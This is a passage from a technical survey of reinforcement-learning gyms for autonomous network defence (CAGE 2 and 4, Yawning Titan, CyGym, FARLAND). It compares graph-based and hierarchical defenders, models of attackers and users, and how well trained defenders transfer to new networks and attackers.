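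The mean of 92.8 also includes some very low scores. The lowest is 16.1, from an episode in which the attacker held more than eight of the ten hosts on average. The mean and standard deviation in the results table would be consistent with about ten episodes this bad in 1,000. However, the table gives the standard deviation as 7.65 and the text of the paper gives it as 0.87 for the same test, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

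This policy handles networks of different shapes even though its observation leaves out the connections between hosts. Yawning Titan probably makes that easy, because the defender can see every compromised host and restore it in one step, while the attacker gets a guaranteed break-in only once every three steps. The connections should matter more in a gym where the defender must infer where an intruder went next.

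### Passing messages along a map of the network

A graph-based policy does use the connections. Nyberg and Johnson turned CAGE 2 into a graph in which hosts and routers are nodes and the links between them are edges. In each round of message passing, every node updates its own list of numbers, h:

new h = h + φ(h, m)

Here m combines the messages from the node's neighbours by keeping the largest value in each position, and φ is a small neural network with the same weights for every node. After one round a node's list reflects its neighbours, and after three rounds every node within three links. The policy then picks a host and a command for it.

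Nyberg and Johnson trained each graph defender for 500,000 steps on a 13-host version of the network, then tested it, without further training, on versions with 10 to 16 hosts. (They count the original CAGE 2 network as 16 hosts here and 13 elsewhere, presumably because the 16 includes the routers.) For comparison, they trained a separate MLP on each of the seven versions. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the defender received no penalty.

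| Hosts | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graph defender, four rounds | 10 | 4 | 44 | 34 | 0 | 34 | 89 |
| Seven MLPs, one per version | 49 | 0 | 77 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The best graph defender by total score, which used three rounds, averaged −113. The seven specialists averaged −78 and untrained MLPs −2,104. So one graph defender transferred to all the other sizes, though it scored somewhat worse than the specialists. Training it took 40 minutes, while training the seven specialist MLPs took 28 minutes in total, or 4 minutes each. At those rates, the graph defender would save training time only with eleven or more layouts.

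Nyberg and Johnson also had to simplify the game by removing the decoys from the defender's actions. An MLP can use each host's position in the row to learn which decoys that host can run, but the graph discards those positions.

King and colleagues kept the decoys by adding more information to the graph, including each host's operating system, files and open ports. They compared a local version, in which each host receives information only from nodes within two links, with one that adds a running summary of the whole network. On the original CAGE 2 network, the local version scored −62.08 and the version with the summary −60.14, about 14 and 10 per cent worse than the competition winner. Adding or removing a single host made little difference, except that removing an enterprise server made the local version worse. Both versions had difficulty with eight extra user machines.

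Their tests in Yawning Titan covered more networks. They trained each defender on a single random network and tested it on 50 new ones of the same size. A score of 1 means no hosts were compromised. With 40 hosts, the version with the summary scored 0.9955, while the better of two earlier methods with fixed inputs scored 0.20. The version with the summary stayed nearly perfect on networks of up to 50 hosts, but beyond that it declined faster than the local version. Results were weaker on small networks. With ten hosts, the local version scored 0.27, barely above the better fixed-input method's 0.25.

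### CAGE Challenge 4

The fourth CAGE competition, which TTCP ran from February to May 2024, made variable networks part of the task. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of whether several learning defenders can protect a network that is too large for one. The setting is a military base that coordinates drone patrols.

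| Network | Security zones | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | public access, admin, office | one for all three zones |
| Deployed Network A | restricted, operational | one per zone |
| Deployed Network B | restricted, operational | one per zone |
| Contractor | drone control | none |

In every episode, each zone gets a new random number of servers (one to six) and user machines (three to ten), so the whole network has 32 to 128 hosts. The attacker starts in the contractor network, where no defender can reach it.

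Each of the five defenders observes only its own zones and gets two flags per host, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. The observation has 16 slots per zone, with zeros for absent hosts, and this padding lets an MLP play CAGE 4. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, give ranges of 92–242 actions and 82–210 observed values per defender, but they seem to have swapped the two lower figures. A defender with one zone has 92 observed values and 82 actions: four commands for each of 16 hosts, two firewall commands for each of eight other zones, and Sleep and Monitor.

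An episode lasts 500 steps, split into three equal phases. No mission has priority in Phase 1, missions in Deployed Network A have priority in Phase 2A, and missions in Deployed Network B have priority in Phase 2B. During Phase 2A, the penalty when a user in Operational Zone A cannot do local work rises from 1 to 10. The approved connections also change, so Operational Zone A should be cut off from every other zone in that phase. Defenders can open and close firewalls, but they incur penalties if they block legitimate work.

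Each message between defenders is limited to eight bits. King and colleagues used two bits for each zone. The first showed whether any host in the zone was compromised, and the second distinguished "no compromise" from "no message".

The Analyse action takes two steps, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. If a policy issues an order while its previous one is still running, the simulator discards the new order without reporting an error. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator still deducts one point for a discarded Restore, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. The standard observation doesn't show whether a defender is busy. KEEP, a graph-based entry with public code, checks this separately. With that check switched off, its score fell by 99.58 points per episode, almost entirely because of penalties for Restore orders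 that never ran.

### Why several learners make training unstable

All five defenders receive the same reward at every step. If the defender of Restricted Zone A correctly restores a server just as a user in Operational Zone B fails to do high-priority work, the defenders of both zones receive the same penalty of at least 10, and PPO counts it against the Restore action. Over enough episodes these coincidences average out, but until then they add noise to every update.

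Each defender also changes the others' task as it learns. In the POMDP described earlier, a fixed attacker is part of P, the probabilities of what happens next. For each defender, the other four are also part of P, so P changes whenever they learn. For example, while the headquarters defender is weak, its neighbour may learn to block all traffic from headquarters. Once the headquarters defender improves, the block only stops people from working, and the neighbour has to unlearn it.

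One common response is to train each defender with a critic that sees the whole network. (The critic is the neural network that predicts the return, and PPO uses its prediction to calculate each action's advantage.) In tests by Singh and colleagues, defenders with such a critic did better in training than defenders with separate local critics, but worse in the final evaluation (−245.66 compared with −179.80). Singh and colleagues think the individual defenders could not use the shared information once they had to act on local observations.

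### Dividing the work within each defender

Another way to simplify the task is to use a hierarchy, in which a master policy chooses a kind of action and a sub-policy fills in the details. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in an earlier CAGE scenario, a hierarchy of specialised agents outperformed each of its members.

For CAGE 4, Singh and colleagues gave each defender an Investigate sub-policy, a Recover sub-policy and a master that chooses between them. In their Expert version, the master is a hand-written rule that calls Recover if there is evidence of an intruder on a host, such as a malicious file, and Investigate otherwise. Because the rule never changes, the sub-policies don't have to adapt to a changing master while they learn. In the Meta version, they freeze the trained sub-policies and train the master. In the Collective version, the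 master and sub-policies learn at the same time.

They trained on 30 versions of the network and tested on 100 random episodes. Expert averaged −129.53, Meta −181.62 and Collective −237.61, while ordinary defenders without a hierarchy averaged −179.80. The hierarchy therefore raised the score only when a person had written the top level. The learned master scored about the same as the ordinary defenders with far fewer recoveries, about 10 per episode compared with 38. Singh and colleagues also report that it trained three to five times as fast, but that excludes the time spent training its sub-policies.

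Hand-written rules can fail too. Singh and colleagues added a third sub-policy, for firewalls. If there was no sign of an intruder, the rule called this sub-policy at random a quarter of the time. Training became unstable with this setup, but the learned master worked well with the same three sub-policies.

The limit on size remains because the sub-policies are still plain neural networks with fixed-size inputs. They could not handle a zone with a seventeenth host.

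### One policy for all five defenders

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) combines a graph with a much shorter list of actions. Its system, TERLA, condenses the graph of a defender's zones into 70 numbers, however many hosts there are. The policy chooses among five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule identifies that host from the alerts. This makes every defender's neural network the same size, so one trained policy can control all five defenders.

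Five separately trained TERLA defenders averaged −2,773, about the same as plain PPO defenders at −2,825. A single TERLA policy used in all five posts did better, at −2,048, possibly because it had learned from all the zones. But Dudman and Bull trained and tested it on the same five parts of the network, varying only the number of hosts, so they did not test it on an unfamiliar kind of network.

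They also gave each defender its own reward instead of a shared one, and withheld observations from a defender until its current action had finished. Plain PPO with both changes scored −6,300, little better than no defence (−6,650), so those changes alone cannot explain TERLA's results. It remains unclear how much of those results came from the graph and how much from the hand-written rule for choosing a host.

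### How the learned defenders ranked

King and colleagues entered five copies of their graph-based defender in the CAGE 4 competition, each trained for its own part of the network. They report that this entry came fifth overall and was the best without hand-written heuristics. According to King and colleagues, the organisers thought other multi-agent learners performed poorly mainly because they could not adapt to networks that changed from episode to episode.

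The table sets published CAGE 4 scores side by side. KEEP is probably the entry that King and colleagues describe.

| Defender | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy with a hand-written master | Singh and colleagues | −129.5 |
| Plain PPO | Singh and colleagues | −179.8 |
| Hierarchy with a learned master | Singh and colleagues | −181.6 |
| KEEP, graph-based | Rice and colleagues, from the leaderboard | −193.7 |
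| One TERLA policy in five posts | Dudman and Bull | −2,048 |
| Plain PPO | Dudman and Bull | −2,825 |

The two plain PPO entries differ by a factor of almost 16, whereas plain PPO and the single TERLA policy, tested in the same study, differ by a factor of only 1.4. Singh and colleagues gave their agents a memory of past alerts and information about malicious files, and stopped them from issuing orders while busy. They also trained on far more data, using a million samples for a single update, which is about as many steps as Dudman and Bull's whole training run. Comparing TERLA with KEEP therefore gives little evidence about which design is better.

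Smaller gaps may be due to chance. When Rice and colleagues repeated KEEP's evaluation with different random draws, the 95 per cent interval for its score was about 22 points wide, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. Retraining changed the score even more. Three runs of a repaired version of KEEP's training program, differing only in their random seeds, ended with scores between −316.72 and −189.97.

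Rice and colleagues also compared training on one fixed layout, as KEEP's released program does, with training on fresh layouts. The defender trained on the fixed layout scored higher at every checkpoint except the last, where it scored 70.4 points lower. This was a single run, and the difference is smaller than the spread between seeds. Still, it is consistent with the results from Yawning Titan and CAGE 2, where defenders that did well on one familiar network could fail on another.

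### Which changes remain untested

These experiments show that a defender can transfer to simulated networks with somewhat more or fewer hosts, or with the same kinds of hosts in a different arrangement. The largest test networks, in CAGE 4, had up to 128 hosts, but no defender there protected more than 48 of them. One defender in Yawning Titan, where hosts are much simpler, protected up to 100.

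These results don't show that a defender can handle a new kind of service. King and colleagues' policy has a separate input for each operating system and file type in the gym, so an unfamiliar one would have no input of its own. CAGE 4 does vary the services on each host, but the standard observation contains only the two alert flags per host, so a defender could score well there without learning anything about the services.

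New commands are harder to accommodate than extra hosts. A graph-based or entity-based policy can apply its commands to any number of hosts, but the list of commands is fixed when training begins. CAGE 4 has two firewall commands that CAGE 2 lacks, so King and colleagues had to add an output for them and train new defenders.

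## How are attackers and ordinary users modelled?

Most of the experiments so far changed the network and kept the attacker the same. The attacker determines which situations a defender meets in training, and the simulated users determine how often an alarm is false and how much harm a heavy-handed response does. Hicks and colleagues count both the attacker and the users as part of the gap between a gym and a real network. Training against an attacker that is too simple, predictable or conspicuous produces a brittle defender. If the gym has no users, the defender may learn to keep intruders out by disrupting everyone's work.

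### Fixed scripts

The designer of a scripted attacker specifies its moves and the rule that orders them. B-line and Meander, the two active attackers in CAGE 2, have the same moves. B-line has part of the route built in, so it breaks into only the machines it needs. Meander explores the network one subnet at a time, taking root access on every machine in a subnet before it moves to the next (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*).

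This makes Meander much slower than B-line, so the defender gets more time and more alarms. In the undefended attack worked out earlier, B-line scanned the operational server at step 12. Meander needs three steps (scan, exploit, escalate) for each of the four other user machines and the three enterprise servers, so it spends at least 21 steps before it reaches the third subnet.

Scripts take little compute to run, are easy to debug and make scores comparable. However, a defender can do well against them by recognising which script it faces. According to Potteiger and colleagues, the CAGE 2 winner did this with one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a hand-written rule that chose between them during the episode. If an intruder behaves like neither script, neither policy is the right choice.

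### State machines with probabilities

CAGE 4 replaces the fixed order with probabilities. Its standard attacker tracks the state of each host it knows about: known, scanned, user access or root access. Each state has two versions, depending on whether the attacker has searched that host's subnet for other machines. A ninth state marks hosts where it has nothing left to do. On each turn the attacker picks a host at random, then picks an action with probabilities that depend on the host's state.

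The designer has to supply three tables: the probability of each action in each state, the next state if the action succeeds, and the next state if it fails. For hosts in a subnet that the attacker has already searched, CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview* gives these probabilities:

| State of the host | Actions and their probabilities | State after success |
|---|---|---|
| known | quick scan 0.5, quiet scan 0.5 | scanned |
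| scanned | check for decoys 0.25, exploit 0.75 | scanned after a check, user access after an exploit |
| user access | escalate privileges 1 | root access |
| root access | disrupt a service 0.5, degrade services 0.5 | root access |

These are the probabilities of choosing an action, and a chosen action can still fail. When it does, the host stays in the same state, according to the CAGE Challenge code documentation.

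The table is enough to calculate how quickly the attacker takes a particular server. This example assumes that the server is the only host the attacker knows, nobody defends it, an exploit works half the time and every other action always works. On each turn in the "scanned" state, the attacker has a 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 probability of getting in and a 0.625 probability of staying in that state.

| After turn | Known | Scanned | User access | Root access |
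|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.391 | 0.234 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.146 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.092 | 0.756 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.847 |

The scan and the escalation take one turn each, so the exploit has n − 2 turns in which to succeed:

P(root access by turn n) = 1 − 0.625^(n−2), for n ≥ 2

The attacker therefore has an 85 per cent chance of controlling the server within six turns. If it knows four hosts and picks among them at random, the chance falls to 7 per cent, rising to 66 per cent after 20 turns. The average time to root access rises from 4.7 turns to 18.7. The gym also has a setting that makes the attacker pick a server 75 per cent of the time. If the target is the only server among the four hosts, this setting cuts the average to 6.2 turns, making the attacker three times as fast without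 giving it any new technique.

A turn can last several simulation steps. TTCP lists one step for a quick scan, three for a quiet one, two for a decoy check, four for an exploit and two for an escalation. With a single known host, the attacker needs 13.3 steps on average.

This attacker's route changes from episode to episode, so a defender can't memorise it. However, the attacker has no plan. If the defender removes it from a host, that host's state changes but the probabilities do not. A quick scan has a 75 per cent chance of raising an alert and a quiet scan only 25 per cent, yet the attacker keeps choosing between them with equal probability, however often the defender has caught it.

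TTCP's announcement says that each attacker in CAGE 4 will use a randomly selected strategy, but under its evaluation rules every entry is tested against the standard state-machine attacker for 100 episodes, so the leaderboard scores measure defence against one kind of attacker.

### Planners and probabilistic programs

TTCP labels most of the attacker's moves in CAGE 4 with entries from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The labels show which real techniques the moves represent, but the state machine does not use them.

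A planner could search for a chain of techniques that reaches a goal set by the designer, who also states what the attacker must already have to use each technique and what it gains. If the goal is "Service Stop" on a server, the planner can work backwards to find that the attacker needs root access, which requires user access. User access requires finding a vulnerable service with a scan, and the scan requires the server's address. With the CAGE 4 durations, the whole chain takes 10 time steps with a quick scan or 12 with a quiet one. The planner picks the quick scan if it is set to minimise time and the quiet one if it is set to minimise alerts.

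If the defender closes one route, a planner can look for another. But it can only combine the techniques in its list, and the result depends on whether the designer has stated each technique's requirements correctly. ATT&CK doesn't supply the probability that a technique works on a particular network, so the designer has to estimate that too.

FARLAND's conventional attackers are probabilistic programs, ordinary code that makes random draws as it runs. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) says that FARLAND represents the network's state probabilistically and supports deceptive attackers, which a later section covers. The paper also says that FARLAND focuses more on network traffic than on what happens on individual hosts.

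A program has an advantage over a small state machine because one early random draw can shape the whole episode. Suppose a program makes half of all attackers use only quiet scans and the other half only quick ones. Quiet scans would be as common overall as in CAGE 4. But if the defender finds traces of three scans that raised no alert, the odds are 27 to 1 that this attacker is the quiet kind, because a quiet scan is three times as likely as a quick one to go unnoticed. The defender should then check hosts more often, even when it receives no alerts. Against the CAGE 4 attacker, the same traces would not help predict the next scan.

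The designer still has to invent the types of attacker and choose how common each one is. Potteiger and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in FARLAND that trained defenders against a series of increasingly difficult attackers. Such a series covers more behaviour than B-line and Meander, but each attacker still follows a policy fixed before training.

### Behaviour trees and new capabilities

A behaviour tree divides a goal into subtasks and tracks which of them are complete. Each node returns "running", "success" or "failure". A sequence node moves to its next subtask only when the current one succeeds, a fallback node tries alternatives, and a parallel node runs several subtasks at once.

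Potteiger and colleagues use such a tree to train attackers for an extended version of CAGE 2. The tree determines the attacker's rewards as it learns by PPO, but doesn't choose its moves (the next section covers learned attackers more fully). The extended version adds a denial-of-service attack, which floods a host with traffic, and a stealthy exploit, which the defender's Monitor action detects 10 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary exploit. B-line's route requires four exploits. The chance that all four go unnoticed is about 1 in 160,000 with the ordinary exploit and 66 per cent with the stealthy one.

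When both new capabilities are available, the tree rewards four stages in order:

1. Flood at least three hosts to distract the defender.
2. Break into an enterprise server from the user subnet.
3. Break into the operational server from the enterprise subnet.
4. Keep disrupting the operational server.

The attacker can't advance on a host while flooding it, so it has to learn when to stop flooding. Against the defender that won CAGE 2, an attacker trained on the gym's original rewards disrupted the operational server in 24 per cent of steps. Attackers trained on the tree's rewards did so in 73 per cent, or 67 per cent if they were also told which stage they had reached. B-line and Meander, which don't use the new capabilities, never disrupted the server.

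This method lets the attacker's capabilities change between scenarios, but not during an episode. The researchers add the new actions and then train a new attacker against a defender that has never encountered those actions. The tree also reflects its designers' idea of a good attack. Its later rewards become available only after the attacker has flooded three hosts as a diversion, so an attacker that skipped this step would earn nothing from the tree, even if it reached the server sooner. Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge that an expert has to design each tree by hand.

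### Exploits that the defender doesn't know about

In all these models, the defender can train against every technique the attacker has. Real attackers sometimes use a zero-day, an exploit for a weakness the defender doesn't yet know about. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) represents this as a difference in what the two sides know.

Each exploit in their simulator has a list of the device configurations it works on, a duration, a probability of success, an effect on the device and a value to the attacker. The simulator draws a random selection of exploits from the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute. Some of them are common knowledge. The attacker also holds a private exploit, z, and the defender knows only the distribution D from which it came. The defender then looks for the policy with the highest average result over all the exploits that the attacker might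 hold:

maximise E[U(attacker's policy, defender's policy; z)], where z is drawn from D

Here U is the defender's total payoff. Suppose the attacker holds one of ten equally likely exploits, four of which work on the remote-access server, and a break-in there would reduce U by 50. The expected loss from leaving the server connected is then 20. If disconnecting it would reduce U by 15, the defender should disconnect it, even without knowing which exploit the attacker holds. If only two of the ten exploits worked on that server, the expected loss would be 10, and the defender should leave it connected.

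"Unknown" therefore means that the defender doesn't know which exploit on a list the attacker has. This is useful for studying precautions, but the defender's ignorance is mild, because it assigns the exploit a probability from the start and the database contains only weaknesses that have already been published. The format also lets an exploit change a device's current state but not corrupt the saved copies from which the defender restores it. Real intruders can attack backups, which a defender trained in CyGym would never have had to consider.

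In Lanier and Vorobeychik's formal model, discovery is also easy because the defender learns of the exploit as soon as the attacker uses it. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the defender must first discover and analyse an exploit, which can take a long time on a real network.

A harder test would use some exploits written by a separate team and kept out of both the defender's training and its list of possibilities. This would prevent preparation for those particular exploits. The team would still be limited to attacks that it could imagine and the simulator could represent.

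CyGym's main example imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. In the version with a zero-day, the trained defender's average score against the trained attacker was −32, compared with −108 for a defender that did nothing. A fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets did far worse, averaging −1,500, probably because a reset discards users' work since the last saved copy. The same routine could have looked sensible in a gym that didn't model users' work.

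### Why a gym needs ordinary users

If nothing happens on a network except attacks, every event is a sign of an attack, and a defender can learn to react to any event. Green agents, which simulate ordinary users, prevent this by producing harmless activity. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the green agent in CAGE 2 as a source of false positives for the defender. CAGE 4 puts a green agent on every host. On each turn the agent does local work, contacts a server or rests. The first two actions each have a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alert.

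A false-alert rate of 1 per cent is enough to make most alerts false. If the attacker runs a quick scan against a given host in one step out of every 1,000, and the user there acts in every step, only about 7 per cent of the alerts on that host will be due to the attacker. A network of 80 such hosts would produce about 400 false alerts in a 500-step episode. A defender that wiped a machine after every alert would spend most of its time wiping clean machines.

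Users can also affect the penalty for a defensive action. The penalty for Restore is the same on every host in CAGE 2, but in CAGE 4 it depends on how often the host's user tries to work during the five steps that Restore takes. In Operational Zone A, it can reach 5 points in the first phase of the mission and 50 in the second. The defender in CAGE 4 therefore has a reason to learn when to intervene as well as where.

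Users can also let the attacker in. A green agent in CAGE 4 sometimes opens a phishing email, which gives the attacker a foothold on that host. It can also bring the attacker into its zone by using a compromised service. A defender therefore can't assume that a zone it has cleared will stay clear, even if its firewalls block every direct route.

CyGym models work directly. Each device generates jobs with software requirements, a duration and a value, and passes any job it can't run to a connected device that can. The defender earns the value of completed jobs and loses whatever the attacker gains. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of a job from 0.1 to 10, the trained defender scanned for intruders less often, because scanning interrupted work. Scanning less often is good judgement only if the designer has set the value of work correctly.

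### Generating user behaviour and checking it

In CAGE 4, false alerts occur independently at a constant rate. On a real network they often come in patterns, for example when one faulty program repeats the same request all day. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to produce more realistic activity by running real software in an emulator. A program called Droids builds each user's day from three kinds of job. Primitive jobs carry out single actions, stochastic jobs add random choices and delays, and composite jobs run other jobs in sequence or at the same time. A settings file controls how often a user is active, how much the timing varies and how the activity divides between web browsing and file sharing.

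In one example, five users browse websites and fetch files while an attacker works from two machines it already controls. The attacker's activity consists of the same kinds of job as the users'. This should make it harder for a detector to spot the attacker just from timing differences caused by using a different program to generate its activity.

Hürten and colleagues recorded four versions of this traffic and trained a neural network to separate harmless connections from four stages of an attack. In one version, web browsers repeatedly tried to send usage data to an outside address that the network could not look up. These failed lookups made up about 216,000 of 238,000 connections, and none were malicious. They report that detection can collapse when the mix of traffic changes in this way. They describe such changes as minor, although here the share of traffic using UDP, the protocol that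 carried the lookups, rose from about 20 to 90 per cent. The neural network only detects attacks, but a defender that relied on its alerts would have the same problem.

Timing also affects detectors' scores. With more realistic delays between actions, attack traffic fell from 9.2 per cent of connections to 1.5 per cent. The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. It was 0.85 to 0.88 for detectors trained and tested on the two versions with more attack traffic, and 0.74 to 0.78 for those trained and tested on the other two. A designer who makes the attacker act more often to speed up training therefore also makes the detector look better than it would on a network with less attack traffic.

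Hürten and colleagues cite the lengths of connections as evidence that the simulated users resemble real ones. Half the connections last less than 0.05 seconds, but a few very long ones raise the average to 41 seconds, a pattern they call characteristic of real traffic. This is a weak check, because many unrealistic combinations of activity would also produce a few very long connections. A stronger check would compare the simulated users with logs from the office they are meant to represent, including the hours people work, the servers they use and the number of false alerts in a normal week.

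Hürten and colleagues describe statistical models that copy properties of real traffic, such as the size of messages and the time between them. These models can match the recorded traffic closely, but they can't be built without recordings and don't represent why people do what they do. For instance, they can't show how real users might try another server or phone the help desk if the defender isolated a file server.

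Hicks and colleagues consider it critical to validate a simulator's observations and state changes against real or emulated systems. The data for this is hard to get. Lohn and colleagues found that private companies hold much of it and regard it as proprietary, and that privacy law restricts what they can share. They suggest controlled facilities where agents could be trained and tested without their developers seeing the details of the network.

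### Do good defenders need capable attackers?

The CAGE attackers followed simple playbooks written by hand. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues suggested that more realistic challenges might need more intelligent opponents, but left the question open. Hicks and colleagues' concern about brittle defenders supports that suggestion, as do the results from the extended CAGE 2, where B-line and Meander failed completely against a defender that a trained attacker beat most of the time.

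The argument against training attackers is that a capable one would be dangerous if somebody leaked or stole it. Lohn and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether an advanced defender would beat an advanced attacker. They think it might be wise to build the pair only if there is reason to expect the defender to win, which may depend on the industry and the type of attack. They recommend research into which scenarios need trained attackers, and into how to limit an attacker's abilities without weakening the defender that trains against it. Any attacker that researchers build should be deleted or kept secure.

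How much harm a leaked attacker could do depends on the gym where it was trained. An attacker trained in CAGE 2 has learned to choose commands such as "exploit Ent1". It contains no working exploit, and its choices rely on a network of 13 hosts, so the release of experiment code by Potteiger and colleagues seems a small risk. An attacker trained in an emulator such as CyGIL has practised on real software and learned something closer to a usable skill. Language-model attackers, discussed in a later section, are a greater concern because they can draw on knowledge of real systems from outside the gym.

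The realism that makes an attacker a better training partner can therefore also make it more dangerous outside the gym. But a simulated attacker can learn when to wait, when to create a diversion and which machine to take next without handling a working exploit. Simulators can provide much of the benefit at little risk if those decisions are what a defender most needs to practise against. A defender that also has to recognise the detailed traces of real attack tools needs an emulator, and the attacker trained there would need much tighter protection.

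## Do defenders trained against some attackers cope with others?

The winner of CAGE Challenge 2 used a hand-written rule to switch between a policy trained against B-line and one trained against Meander. A simple rule can tell the two scripts apart because they differ early in the attack. In the undefended attack worked out earlier, B-line scans an enterprise server at step 5, when Meander would still be attacking the user machines, so a scan that early points to B-line.

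Entrants could train against the same scripts that the organisers used for scoring, so the winning score measures how well a defender recognises a known attacker and gives a prepared reply. The winner did this very well, with a total of −54.57 over both attackers and three episode lengths. *Beyond CAGE*, by Melody Wolk and colleagues at Apple, analyses the team's own six entries and compares them with a defender that knew which attacker it faced and whose alarms were never false or missing. That defender's total was −54.73. This is not a strict upper limit, because the Apple team trained the defender with mostly default settings.

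Four of the top five entries combined specialists with a selector. The winner of the first CAGE competition had done the same, with a learned selector instead of a rule. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* reports the winner's average scores over 100 steps as −8.09 against B-line and −4.58 against Meander, again the attackers used in its training. Le and Stadler trained and scored a separate defender for each attacker, so no defender had to identify which attacker it faced. None of these scores measures how a defender copes with a third kind of attacker.

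### A weaker attacker that caused more damage

Wolk and colleagues tested this in 2022 by making a small change to Meander. The original keeps a list of the machines it has exploited and doesn't attack them again, even after the defender has removed it from them, unless its latest exploit failed. The new version, RandomMeander, may attack any machine it knows about. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, but it also returns to those it has lost. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

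| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 | +178.43 |
| Simple rule that uses only Restore | −192.62 | −175.22 | +17.40 |
| Vote among five ensembles (2nd place) | −19.45 | −26.83 | −7.38 |
| Vote among seven policies (6th) | −19.81 | −26.34 | −6.53 |
| PPO trained on a series of scenarios (8th) | −18.24 | −24.68 | −6.44 |
| The same idea with learned action masking (9th) | −24.31 | −26.95 | −2.64 |
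| Tuned PPO (10th) | −22.82 | −37.54 | −14.72 |
| Two-level PPO (14th) | −57.89 | −42.08 | +15.81 |

With no defender (first row), RandomMeander does less damage than Meander, so the trained defenders' extra losses against it must come from its unfamiliar behaviour. Against Meander, a machine the defender has cleaned usually stays clean, so a defender can learn to neglect it. Wolk and colleagues think part of the result is explained by RandomMeander returning to machines it has lost.

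Five of the six defenders did worse against unfamiliar attackers, but all six still did far better than the simple rule. The other defender, the two-level policy, improved, possibly because it had adapted less closely to the training attackers, but it was still the weakest of the six.

Changing the network harmed the defender's performance more than this change in the attacker did. When the Apple team swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers, the total for its second-placed entry fell from −57.14 to −172.3, probably because the defender's decoys no longer suited the machines where it had learned to place them. Adding attack routes between otherwise unchanged machines lowered the total only to −71.2.

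A later test in CAGE 4 produced much larger losses. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which has the same states and actions as the standard attacker but chooses its actions with different probabilities. For example, when it has user access on a host whose subnet it has not yet searched, it tries to gain root access 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. It also tends to return to hosts it already controls and disrupt them. Against Wrecker, the score of KEEP, the graph-based defender, fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and the score of the hierarchy with a hand-written master fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

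Both defenders lost about six times as much against Wrecker as before, partly because Wrecker was unfamiliar and partly because it would do more damage against any defender. Testing a defender trained against Wrecker would help to separate these effects. If that defender also scored about −1,100, unfamiliarity would explain little of KEEP's loss.

### One policy for both known attackers

Farooq (2025), in *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning*, tried to replace the specialists with a single policy for CAGE 2. The method combines reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers:

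1. Train one PPO defender against B-line and another against Meander.
2. Record 2,000 episodes of 100 steps for each defender, and keep the best 5 per cent.
3. Merge and shuffle the records, each of which pairs an observation with the action that the defender took.
4. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the action from the observation.

At those settings, each specialist supplies 100 good episodes, or 10,000 examples. Farooq also trained a separate forest for each attacker. These forests improved on the reward of plain PPO by up to 23 per cent, while the combined forest improved on it by about 18 per cent. Adding the previous action and reward to the observation raised the average reward by a further 4 to 6 per cent, but the confidence intervals overlapped with those of the forests without it.

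The combined forest beat even an idealised selector that always chose the right specialist, although Farooq also found that specialists did better than general defenders. Both results make sense if the selector could choose only from the plain PPO specialists. The forest's gain would then come from copying good episodes rather than from learning about both attackers at once. A forest trained on all the episodes did worse, which supports this reading. PPO picks its actions at random from its learned probabilities, so its best episodes probably contain fewer poor actions, as well as more luck.

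Farooq tested the combined forest only against B-line and Meander, so "general" here refers only to those two attackers. Specialists trained against one of these scripted attackers did badly against the other. Farooq lists new attackers as an open question.

### A distribution of tasks instead of one game

Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) argued in *Network Defense is Not a Game* that researchers should stop treating network defence as a game with fixed rules, such as chess. The attacker's techniques, the services that users need and the actions open to the defender can all change, so a policy that does well under one combination may fail under another.

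They propose to define the task as a probability distribution D over whole environments, each with its own network, users and attacker. In the notation used earlier, the defender should then

maximise E[J(policy, e)], where e is drawn from D

and J is the return in environment e. The designer has to set limits on D, because nobody could learn or test a policy for every imaginable attacker. Stating those limits also makes clear where a policy has been shown to work. A distribution can also supply a curriculum, which starts the defender on easy environments and moves it to harder ones as it improves.

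Training against varied behaviour doesn't guarantee that a defender will cope with it. In a network of ten machines, one defender learned to lure a data thief into a fake network. The same algorithm was then trained against a thief that mixed in actions typical of ordinary users. Although the defender faced this behaviour throughout training, the thief still got the real data most of the time.

Four years later, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues tested the idea in FARLAND in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025). They varied the number of hosts and subnets, the number of machines compromised at the start, the episode length, the attacker's aim and how far the attacker strayed from its usual behaviour. The program widened the ranges of these settings when the defender's average score reached a set level and narrowed them when the score fell.

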